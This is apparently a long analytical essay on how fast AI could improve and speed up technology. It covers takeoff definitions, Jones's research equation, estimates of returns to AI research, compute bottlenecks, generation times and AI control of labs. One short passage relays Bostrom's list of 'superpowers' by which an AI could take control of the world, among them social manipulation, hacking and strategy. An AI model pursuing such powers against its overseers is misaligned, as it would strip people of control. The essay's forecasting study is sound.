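Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI to improve without a sudden jump. A commenter on the same essay quotes his argument that a powerful technology usually comes after worse versions of it. He says that when an invention has needed a key insight, people have almost always found the insight long before they needed it, or found a weak form of it and improved it over many years.

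He considers nuclear weapons the best counterexample, but notes that their abrupt arrival had special causes. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. He also accepts that a machine-learning system can go from very poor to excellent within a few days of training, but he is concerned with how much better the finished system is than earlier ones.

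Christiano made this view testable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output currently takes decades to double, so a continuous rise that met his definition of "slow" would still be extremely fast by historical standards. It could easily fit into the months or years of Bostrom's moderate takeoff.

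A gradual rise could also go unnoticed in economic figures until quite late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an online post, gives an example in which AI systems are perfect substitutes for human workers, AI output triples every year and human output stays constant. World output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Over the five years ending with that one, the economy grows by about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. In the first four of those years it grows 1.98-fold, just short of the doubling that Christiano's test requires, even though AI output triples every year without any jump.

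Bostrom's recent remarks leave more room for a gradual process. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, September 2025) reports that he told *The London Standard* that "It's all happening now" and that the speed of recent developments had impressed him. He was talking about progress toward human-level AI, so this is weak evidence about what happens afterwards. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models the arrival of superintelligence as a single launch, but adds in a footnote that there may be no such moment, only a "continuous and distributed process" of advances, deployments and integration into the economy.

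In the same paper, Bostrom treats the final step as partly a matter of choice. He divides the time before launch into the years needed to build a system capable of human-level general intelligence and a deliberate pause before its full deployment. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years, during which researchers test the system and raise its abilities slowly. This assumes that they can control the pace. Such a gradual rise differs greatly from a machine becoming superintelligent within days, although Bostrom does not withdraw his earlier view.

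Genewein and colleagues also question whether the arrival of human-level AI would bring a single great change. They think that if AI progress keeps accelerating, the result may be better described as a series of transformative changes across science and technology.

### What a gradual rise would do to the century

If AI improves gradually, systems that are not yet superintelligent will already be speeding up technology. Suppose technology advances at an average of twice its normal rate in the first year, and this multiple then doubles annually, to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. After five years the world has made progress that would have taken 62 years at the old rate, and it completes the century during the sixth. Now suppose technology advances at its normal rate for five years and a superintelligence then produces a century of progress in the sixth. The totals after six years are similar, with 126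 years of progress in the gradual case and 105 in the abrupt one, but only the abrupt case fits a century of progress into one year.

The gradual version reaches that pace in its seventh year, when the speed-up factor is 128. By then, the inventions people would have made in the first hundred years already exist. The seventh year would have to bring a second century's technology, after researchers had made many of the easier discoveries.

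A sudden rise to superintelligence makes a century of progress in a year easiest to imagine, but it would also leave the least time to prepare the equipment. The new superintelligence would have to start with laboratories, factories and robots that people had built for a much slower pace of research. After a gradual rise, earlier AI systems might already have spent several years designing better equipment.

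## The feedback loop in AI research

Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is hard to use for forecasting because nobody can measure either quantity. Most of the recent work instead uses an equation from growth economics. Researchers can estimate its terms from data, though with difficulty.

Researchers usually apply the idea of a feedback loop to AI software, meaning the algorithms, training data and code, and assume that the supply of computer chips stays fixed. Better software can go into use almost at once, while a chip factory takes years to build. A dramatic acceleration in AI progress through software alone would be called a "software intelligence explosion".

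### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

*A* is the level of technology. For AI, it usually means the efficiency of the software, or how little computing power a system needs to reach a given performance. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the computation needed to train a system to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, *A* rose 700-fold. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

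The exponent *λ*, like the 0.75 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, accounts for duplicated effort. If *λ* is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent *β* accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If *β* is 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate a given workforce can achieve by about a quarter. With a fixed number of human researchers, the technology's percentage growth rate would therefore keep falling. Jones attributed steady growth to the steady rise in the number of researchers.

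AI could supply that rise itself. Suppose AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed amount of computing power, *C*. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into the equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). If *λ* is greater than *β*, growth accelerates as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if *λ* is smaller, growth slows. Most authors write the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β*. They call *r* the returns to research effort, and it is roughly the number of times the software doubles when the total research done on it doubles.

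Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, uses *r* differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), *r* is the whole exponent, 1+*λ*−*β*. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but with *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, the usual *r* is 1.5 and Ord's is 1.2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

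| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, *r* is about 0.6 and progress keeps slowing. If it takes only one and a half times as many, *r* is about 1.7 and each doubling is faster than the last. In that second case, efficiency would become infinite after eight months if nothing intervened.

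### A worked example

With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^0.2. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. The doubling times form a geometric series that adds up to about 7.7 times the first. If the first doubling took six months, *A* would become infinite in the model in a little under four years.

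The acceleration would be mild for a long time, though. Progress becomes ten times as fast only when *A*^0.2 reaches 10, which requires *A* to rise 100,000-fold. That takes about three and a half years, or 90% of the time *A* takes to reach infinity. The rest of the growth happens in the last four or five months. Real software would almost certainly hit a limit during those months, if not before.

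The example also starts at the old pace, which leaves out the jump that could come when AI first takes over the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large the new workforce might be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading AI companies currently employ thousands. The estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, and it holds only if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

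The paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, lists four frictions that could weaken the loop:

- Research has diminishing returns.
- It needs computing power for experiments and data for training.
- Some research tasks may be hard to automate.
- Some steps, especially long training runs, take time however many researchers there are.

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. But AI systems can learn from their own attempts where results are quick to check, as in coding, mathematics and much of AI research. A shortage of data would probably slow AI's progress more in fields such as biology, where feedback is slower and more expensive.

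### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* from past human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates, as reported by Chan and colleagues, range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1, just above the threshold, to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields extend below it, to 0.7 and 0.4.

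Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, to calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, that *r* stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

But a *λ* of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers made progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the ratio *λ*/*β* is still about right, since the data don't allow good estimates of the two exponents separately. The timing depends on the exponents as well as the ratio, however. Keeping *r* at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, a lower *λ* gives a much slower acceleration:

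| *λ* | *β* | Rise in *A* before progress is ten times as fast | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | About 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | About 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | About 960,000-fold | 37 months |

Paper counts are also a crude measure of effort, because ideas move between fields. For example, researchers building language models borrowed residual connections, a way of wiring a neural network, from computer vision. The estimate uses a single average growth rate for each field's output, so it depends on the assumption that software improved at a constant rate.

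Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing power after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By their figures, research inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts *r* at about 0.96. This method has the opposite flaw, since it leaves out academic research that OpenAI used. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would raise the estimate.

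The estimates also measure *A* by the efficiency of training an AI, but the substitution *L* = *CA* needs the efficiency of running one. Better training can produce a more capable system instead of more copies, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Ord points out that an equation about efficiency describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

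Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* from related fields, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They estimated that *r* is roughly 1 to 4 for AI software, and lowered that range to between 0.5 and 2 for a case where the hardware stops growing.

Davidson and Tom Houlden later worked out a central estimate of *r* in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start with the 1.4 for computer vision and double it because better training also makes models more capable. They raise the result to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run, then reduce it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would no longer grow. They reduce it again to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger computers for which to find new algorithms, and to 1.2 because many of the easier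 discoveries will be gone by 2030. Each of these five adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. Their full range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the probability that it exceeds 1 at about 60%.

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different input values. From these, they estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress in one year requires six years of software progress.

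Most of the speed-up in the central case comes from the initial eightfold jump in software progress, which already amounts to four years of overall AI progress per year. The feedback loop adds little, since each doubling of the software takes only about 3% less time than the last. In the model, *r* also falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, so a starting value of 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to those limits. A forecast of three years of progress in one therefore doesn't depend much on whether *r* is slightly above or below 1, but a forecast of ten years in one usually needs a larger initial jump or a higher *r*.

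Even a feedback loop that gradually slows could produce fast progress at first. Eth and Davidson give an example in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet the software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They estimate very roughly that this is similar to the recent yearly gain from software and hardware combined.

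### Computing power for experiments

The most serious objection is that AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a software explosion, the number of researchers would grow enormously while the chips available for experiments stayed the same. Whether progress could still accelerate depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If *σ* is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of computers. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing without more computing power. Similarly, cooks sharing one oven can save some time by planning better, but the oven still limits how many loaves they can bake at once.

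Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies. If *σ* is above 1, progress still accelerates when *λ* exceeds *β*. If *σ* is exactly 1, only labour's share of research input counts. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of that input at OpenAI, which would cut all their estimates of *r* to a third, putting every one below 1. If *σ* is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

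To estimate *σ*, they gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that would suggest the two are easy to substitute for each other. The first estimate of *σ* was 2.58, well into the range where an explosion is possible.

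Their second model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. The value of some discoveries may be measurable only in tests nearly as large as a company's biggest training run. As those runs grow, the same chips can perform fewer such tests. With this model, they estimated *σ* at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

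The data are too weak to decide between the two models. They consist of 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most of those years, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs whose effect the second model is supposed to estimate. The first result also depends heavily on how they calculated computer prices. When they used a different method, *σ* fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold.

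More efficient software reduces the compute a given experiment needs, which Eth and Davidson offer as one way around the problem. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, they could all run their own experiments at that scale. This helps only if experiments of a fixed size remain useful. If the useful size grows in proportion to the best models, the efficiency gains cancel out, because they make both larger.

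Eth and Davidson also note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Researchers who can do this need fewer large tests. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed ability to generalise from small tests doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at it. They might, because they could put a lot of thought into designing each experiment, but there isn't yet much evidence either way.

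A shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration, but only after a large speed-up. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a case in which labour and computing power are weak complements, with *σ* of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. This ceiling is very sensitive to *σ*. If the two inputs have equal weight, the same formula gives 32 times the original pace when *σ* is 0.83, but only twice the original pace when it is 0.5.

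Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical analysis of old data will not resolve this, and that someone should run experiments. They suggest, for example, giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Testing whether discoveries carry over to the largest models would be harder, since only a few companies can afford to train one.

### Research that only people can do

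The substitution *L* = *CA* also assumes that AI does every part of the research. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), AI can do only a share of the tasks, and that share grows as it improves. The simpler equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible.

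In his model, an explosion requires two kinds of progress, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. Efficiency must improve fast enough to supply more and more automated labour, because otherwise a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. AI must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or the people doing the last few would hold everything up.

Tadepalli estimates *r* separately for capability and efficiency. His estimate for capability is 3.45, which he derives from the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth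 for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The 49% is probably too high as an overall forecast, because the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

These results also show that progress can keep accelerating without full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the work, but their share can shrink quickly enough for this to happen. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, with research partly automated, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on a general index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the recent figure at 9% and rising.

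### Generation time

The research equation is continuous, so an improvement in *A* speeds up research immediately. In reality, AI researchers have to design, train and deploy a better system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

The loop's generation time differs from its doubling time, which also depends on how much each trip around the loop improves the system. A loop that takes one second and doubles the system's ability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it, but half the generation time.

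Ord illustrates the idea with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In the model, AI systems do all the work of sustaining Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run on chips that are twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes half a year. If this pattern continues, the times add up to four years, at which point computing speed in the model becomes infinite.

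Suppose instead that designing and making a new generation of chips always takes at least three months. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later one takes three months. After four years, computing speed has risen 32-fold instead of becoming infinite. It then keeps doubling every three months, which is still very fast exponential growth, but the growth rate no longer rises.

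Ord proves more generally that ability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, the system can complete only a finite number of them before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however large the gains are. Ability can still reach infinity in finite time if the gains shrink from one generation to the next, provided they add up without limit and the generations get shorter fast enough.

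Nobody expected a real machine to become infinitely capable, and Ord says as much. His theorem matters more for the shape of the curve on the way up. The standard equation with *λ* greater than *β* has growth accelerating until something outside the model stops it. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is a particularly likely thing to stop it, and he describes how the explosion might then unfold:

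1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. If each generation still improves by the same percentage, growth continues as a much faster exponential.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The speed of the third phase would depend on which feedback loops matter. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades and that improving a model's main training process takes months. An AI might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

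Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. They calculate that if software improved at ten times the present pace, its efficiency would double about every two weeks. If a training run still took three months, each new model would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the last. Developers would more likely shorten the runs or keep improving a model they had already trained.

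Using efficiency gains to shorten training leaves less for building larger systems. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency, which a developer could use to make training three times as fast and the new system ten times as large. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time must halve each time the pace of progress doubles, and their probabilities hardly changed. But this version sets no minimum training time, so it doesn't answer Ord's objection. A minimum of a week would probably make little difference to their forecast of three years of progress in one year, but a minimum of three months might make a large difference.

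Ord's result also makes an explosion harder to recognise. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, the usual equation would suggest a path to infinity, but the same figures also fit a curve that never reaches infinity. An *r* above 1 over some period is therefore only limited evidence of an explosion, and Ord recommends that AI companies also report their generation times.

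He does not conclude that AI progress would be slow. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring a decade of AI progress.

### How far the loop could go

Software also has limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI first automates AI research, software could still become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient. They base this partly on a comparison of AI training with human learning, and they admit to a lot of guesswork. At the recent rate of AI progress, about a tenfold rise in effective compute per year, those gains would equal 6 to 16 years of progress.

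A century of progress at that rate would require improvement by a factor of 10^100. On these estimates, better software alone couldn't produce a century of AI progress in a year, because it would reach its limit first. A new kind of AI or many more chips might raise that limit, but building the chips would make progress depend on the slower feedback loops again.

The software loop could still produce an enormous research workforce for other technologies. Davidson and Houlden, using an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describe a company that starts with 30,000 AI systems that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people. After six years' worth of AI progress, it might have 30 million superintelligent systems that think 120 times as fast as people. Together they would do 3.6 billion researcher-years of work in a year, about 360 times as much as all the world's human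 researchers do now.

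## The argument for rapid technology from an AI that runs labs and factories

A research workforce 360 times as large as today's would still need equipment, materials and some way of doing the manual work before its ideas became working inventions. The argument that AI could provide all of this, and so speed up technology in general, has four premises:

1. AI can do all the thinking that research requires.
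2. There can be far more AI researchers than human ones, and they can work faster.
3. More research effort produces more technology, despite diminishing returns.
4. AI can carry out the physical steps of research and production without waiting for people.

If all four premises are true, technology speeds up, but they don't establish by how much. Fitting a century of progress into a year would require a much stronger version of each premise than fitting it into a decade.

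### Versions of the argument

Bostrom relied mostly on the quality of the AI's thinking when he made the argument in 2003. He expected a superintelligence to develop mature molecular manufacturing, which means building objects with atomic precision, an idea he took from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He then listed what it would make possible:

- very powerful computers
- weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely
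- space travel and self-reproducing interstellar probes
- an end to ageing and disease
- fine control of human mood, emotion and motivation
- whole brain emulation, which he called uploading
- the revival of people frozen after death
- fully realistic virtual reality

Bostrom presents all eight technologies as applications of molecular manufacturing, so the list is closer to one prediction than to eight. If building with atomic precision proved impractical, a superintelligence would have to find another way to achieve each one. Bostrom gives no separate timetable for these technologies and does not discuss what equipment the superintelligence would use.

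In Bostrom's 2014 book, "technology research" is one of six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, another post from the online reading group on the book, lists its uses as creating military force, surveillance and space transport. The other five superpowers are improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking and making money. Superpowers are relative to the abilities of other agents nearby, so an AI that was far better at research than its human rivals could have the technology research superpower even if technology as a whole advanced at only three times the usual rate.

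In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse define a technology explosion as a large and sustained increase in the rate of technological progress. They base their quantitative forecast of one on how fast AI research effort is growing.

Cotra's claim about nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two assumes that a vast population of superhuman AIs already exists. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that in the early 2030s AI would probably surpass the best human experts at every task they can do remotely from a computer. It could then use human labour to build robots. Within perhaps a year or two, she thinks, AIs might control enough machinery to run chip factories, repair them and gather the raw materials.

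Epoch AI finds one part of Cotra's claim quite plausible, that AIs would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research. It is much less sure of the other part, that projects such as nanotechnology mainly lack a large number of excellent workers.

### Can AI do all the thinking?

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. Cotra's forecast for the early 2030s also concerns remote work. Neither covers manual skills or knowledge that people have never written down.

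In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how much this knowledge matters. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings.

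Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AIs on this knowledge, since automating such work is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This second reply is convincing that AI could eventually learn the work, but less convincing that it could do so within a year. Each trial on a real machine takes time, and a chip factory would produce few chips while the AI running it was still making mistakes.

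Some research needs very little of this knowledge. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of general relativity, which Einstein developed through mathematics, thought experiments and years of concentration more than by accumulating data. The first premise is therefore much more likely to hold for theory and software than for chip-making.

### How many AI researchers there could be

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. They get the 25-fold figure by multiplying a tenfold yearly gain from better software and larger training runs by a 2.5-fold yearly rise in the computing power available to run AIs. As evidence for the tenfold gain, they cite a 500-fold drop in prices. A million tokens from a leading OpenAI model cost $20 in late 2022, and less than three years later the same number from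 a better model cost about $0.04.

Other figures suggest slower growth. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that the number of AIs a given set of chips can run has risen a little more than threefold a year. A footnote in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper implies a similar figure. By its reasoning, training efficiency must rise fourfold to halve the cost of running a model, so a tenfold gain would only about triple the number of copies. Together with the growth in chips, that makes AI research effort rise about eightfold a year.

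MacAskill and Moorhouse think counting copies understates the growth, because developers could use the same gains to make each AI smarter. They note that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues. They also mention a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves that four world-class players had suggested. Voting is a poor way to combine chess players' abilities, but the match shows how little extra people can add when a task is hard to divide.

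They then consider the ten years after AI's total research effort first equals that of humanity. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing for lack of power and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but its research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year, or about 100 trillion-fold over the decade.

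Computing power for running AIs grows 1,000-fold in the conservative scenario and 10,000-fold in the aggressive one. Both require many new chips and power stations, so the supply of AI researchers depends partly on how fast industry can grow.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Many theories of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this by dividing the growth rate in various industries, products and firms by the effective number of researchers behind it. They call the result research productivity, and it was falling sharply almost everywhere they looked.

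Their main example is Moore's Law. It now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) reports that their figures imply research productivity halves every 13 years across the whole economy. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes similar results from other studies.

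These results show that the same percentage growth now takes more research, not that research achieves less in absolute terms. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold.

The economy-wide figures are much less encouraging. In the version MacAskill and Moorhouse use, each doubling of productivity means that about nine times as many researchers are needed to keep the same growth rate. This is the main reason a huge increase in research effort brings a much smaller increase in technology.

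How much the growing difficulty of finding ideas would slow AIs also depends on its cause. If researchers made the easiest discoveries first, AIs would face the same problem. But part of the decline may come from what economists call the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that each new researcher has to learn before contributing. AI systems could largely avoid this, because a developer can copy a trained system. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* adds hierarchy and politics within the research community as possible causes, though few people have studied their effects. The historical figures may therefore overstate how much harder research would become for AI, but nobody knows by how much.

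### A century of effort in one year

Suppose, for illustration, that human research effort would have grown by 4% a year for the next hundred years. How much effort would AI need to produce the same technology in a single year?

In the research equation, each year's effort is raised to the power *λ*, the exponent for duplicated work, and the level of technology depends on the running total of the results. The century and the single year end at the same level of technology, so they require the same total. The exponent for ideas getting harder to find, *β*, drops out because the century's rising effort already includes the extra effort that harder discoveries require.

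If parallel work loses nothing (*λ* = 1), the total is a simple sum, counting the first year's effort as 1:

1 + 1.04 + 1.04² + … + 1.04⁹⁹ = (1.04¹⁰⁰ − 1) / 0.04 ≈ 1,240

The AI would need about 1,240 times the starting annual effort. If *λ* is 0.5, each year's effort counts as its square root, and the century's total is about 308. Matching that total in one year would take 308², or about 95,000 times the starting effort. This is much larger because researchers working at the same time duplicate far more work than researchers spread over a hundred years.

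With MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of 0.75, the answer is about 5,100 times. The earlier figure of 460 times would be enough for a hundredfold speed-up only at the start of the year, before discoveries get harder.

With ten million human researchers as the starting workforce, the requirements are:

| *λ* | Effort needed in the year | Researcher-years | Years after AI matches human effort, growing 5-fold a year | Years after AI matches human effort, growing 25-fold a year |
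|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,240 times | 12 billion | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 5,100 times | 51 billion | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 95,000 times | 950 billion | 7.1 | 3.6 |

None of the estimates of how many AI researchers could run in the near term is large enough. *80,000 Hours* describes 10 million digital workers growing to 270 million in a year, if three years of AI progress fit into one. Aschenbrenner's estimate for 2027 was 100 million, and the largest workforce in Davidson and Houlden's example does 3.6 billion researcher-years of work in a year. The same formula gives the amount of ordinary progress each could produce in its first year:

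| AI research effort in the year | If *λ* = 1 | If *λ* = 0.75 | If *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million researcher-years | 9 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 270 million researcher-years | 19 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 3.6 billion researcher-years | 70 years | 42 years | 16 years |

Fitting a century of progress into a decade is much easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to roughly double every year. Their conservative scenario far exceeds that rate, and in their model it produces more than 300 years of progress in ten years.

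If AI research effort grows steadily, though, it might not produce a century of progress in a year even when it reaches the necessary level. By the time effort has risen 5,100-fold, AIs will already have made many of the coming century's inventions, and the next hundred years' worth will take more effort. In the research equation, steady growth in effort eventually leads to a constant speed-up. A workforce growing at 4% a year multiplies about 50-fold in a century, so to keep producing a century of progress every year, AI research effort would have to grow about 50-fold every year.

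The speed-up levels off at about 82 if growth is 25-fold a year, 53 if it is eightfold, and 41 if it is fivefold. These limits don't depend on *λ* or *β*. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention a rate of 75-fold a year, which includes improvements that developers make after a model's main training. That would raise the limit to 110, but the growth would have to last for several years. Their model therefore comfortably supports a century of progress in a decade, but reaches a century in a year only at the top of their range.

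### When thinking is not the only input

So far the calculation has treated thinking as the only input to research. In a variation on MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, thinking supplies 70% of the input and physical labour and equipment the other 30%, based on the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If the physical input did not grow, the thinking needed for a century of progress in a year, with *λ* at 0.75, would rise from 5,100 to about 200,000 times the starting level.

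In that version, extra thinking can still make up for any shortage of equipment. A more pessimistic version, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell, assumes that researchers do the easily divided tasks first and then have less and less to do while they wait for experiments that must happen one after another. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ten million times the effort would raise productivity growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, a 13-fold speed-up, even if ideas never got harder to find. A hundredfold speed-up would take about 10⁵⁷ times the effort, which is infeasible. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that under this assumption, even their claim of a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

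They nevertheless expect thinking to make up for much of the shortage, because AIs could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful experiments. They allow for the physical obstacles by requiring ten times as much research effort, a figure they assume rather than derive.

Their most striking example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to match what it did in one year, which is close to a century of progress in a year for this one task. But medicine did not move forward by 80 years. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had spent decades determining in laboratories, and its predictions leave out details that matter for drugs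 and that experiments still reveal.

### Four degrees of control

How long AI researchers would have to wait for the physical world depends on how much of it they control. Four degrees are useful to distinguish:

- **Adviser.** The AI analyses results and proposes experiments and designs. People decide what to do and then do it.
- **Director of human staff.** The AI makes the decisions and tells people what to do, step by step if necessary.
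- **Operator of automated laboratories.** Robots and other machines carry out the AI's experiments, but it buys equipment and materials from industries that people run.
- **Operator of laboratories and factories.** The AI also makes the instruments, materials, robots and chips that its research needs.

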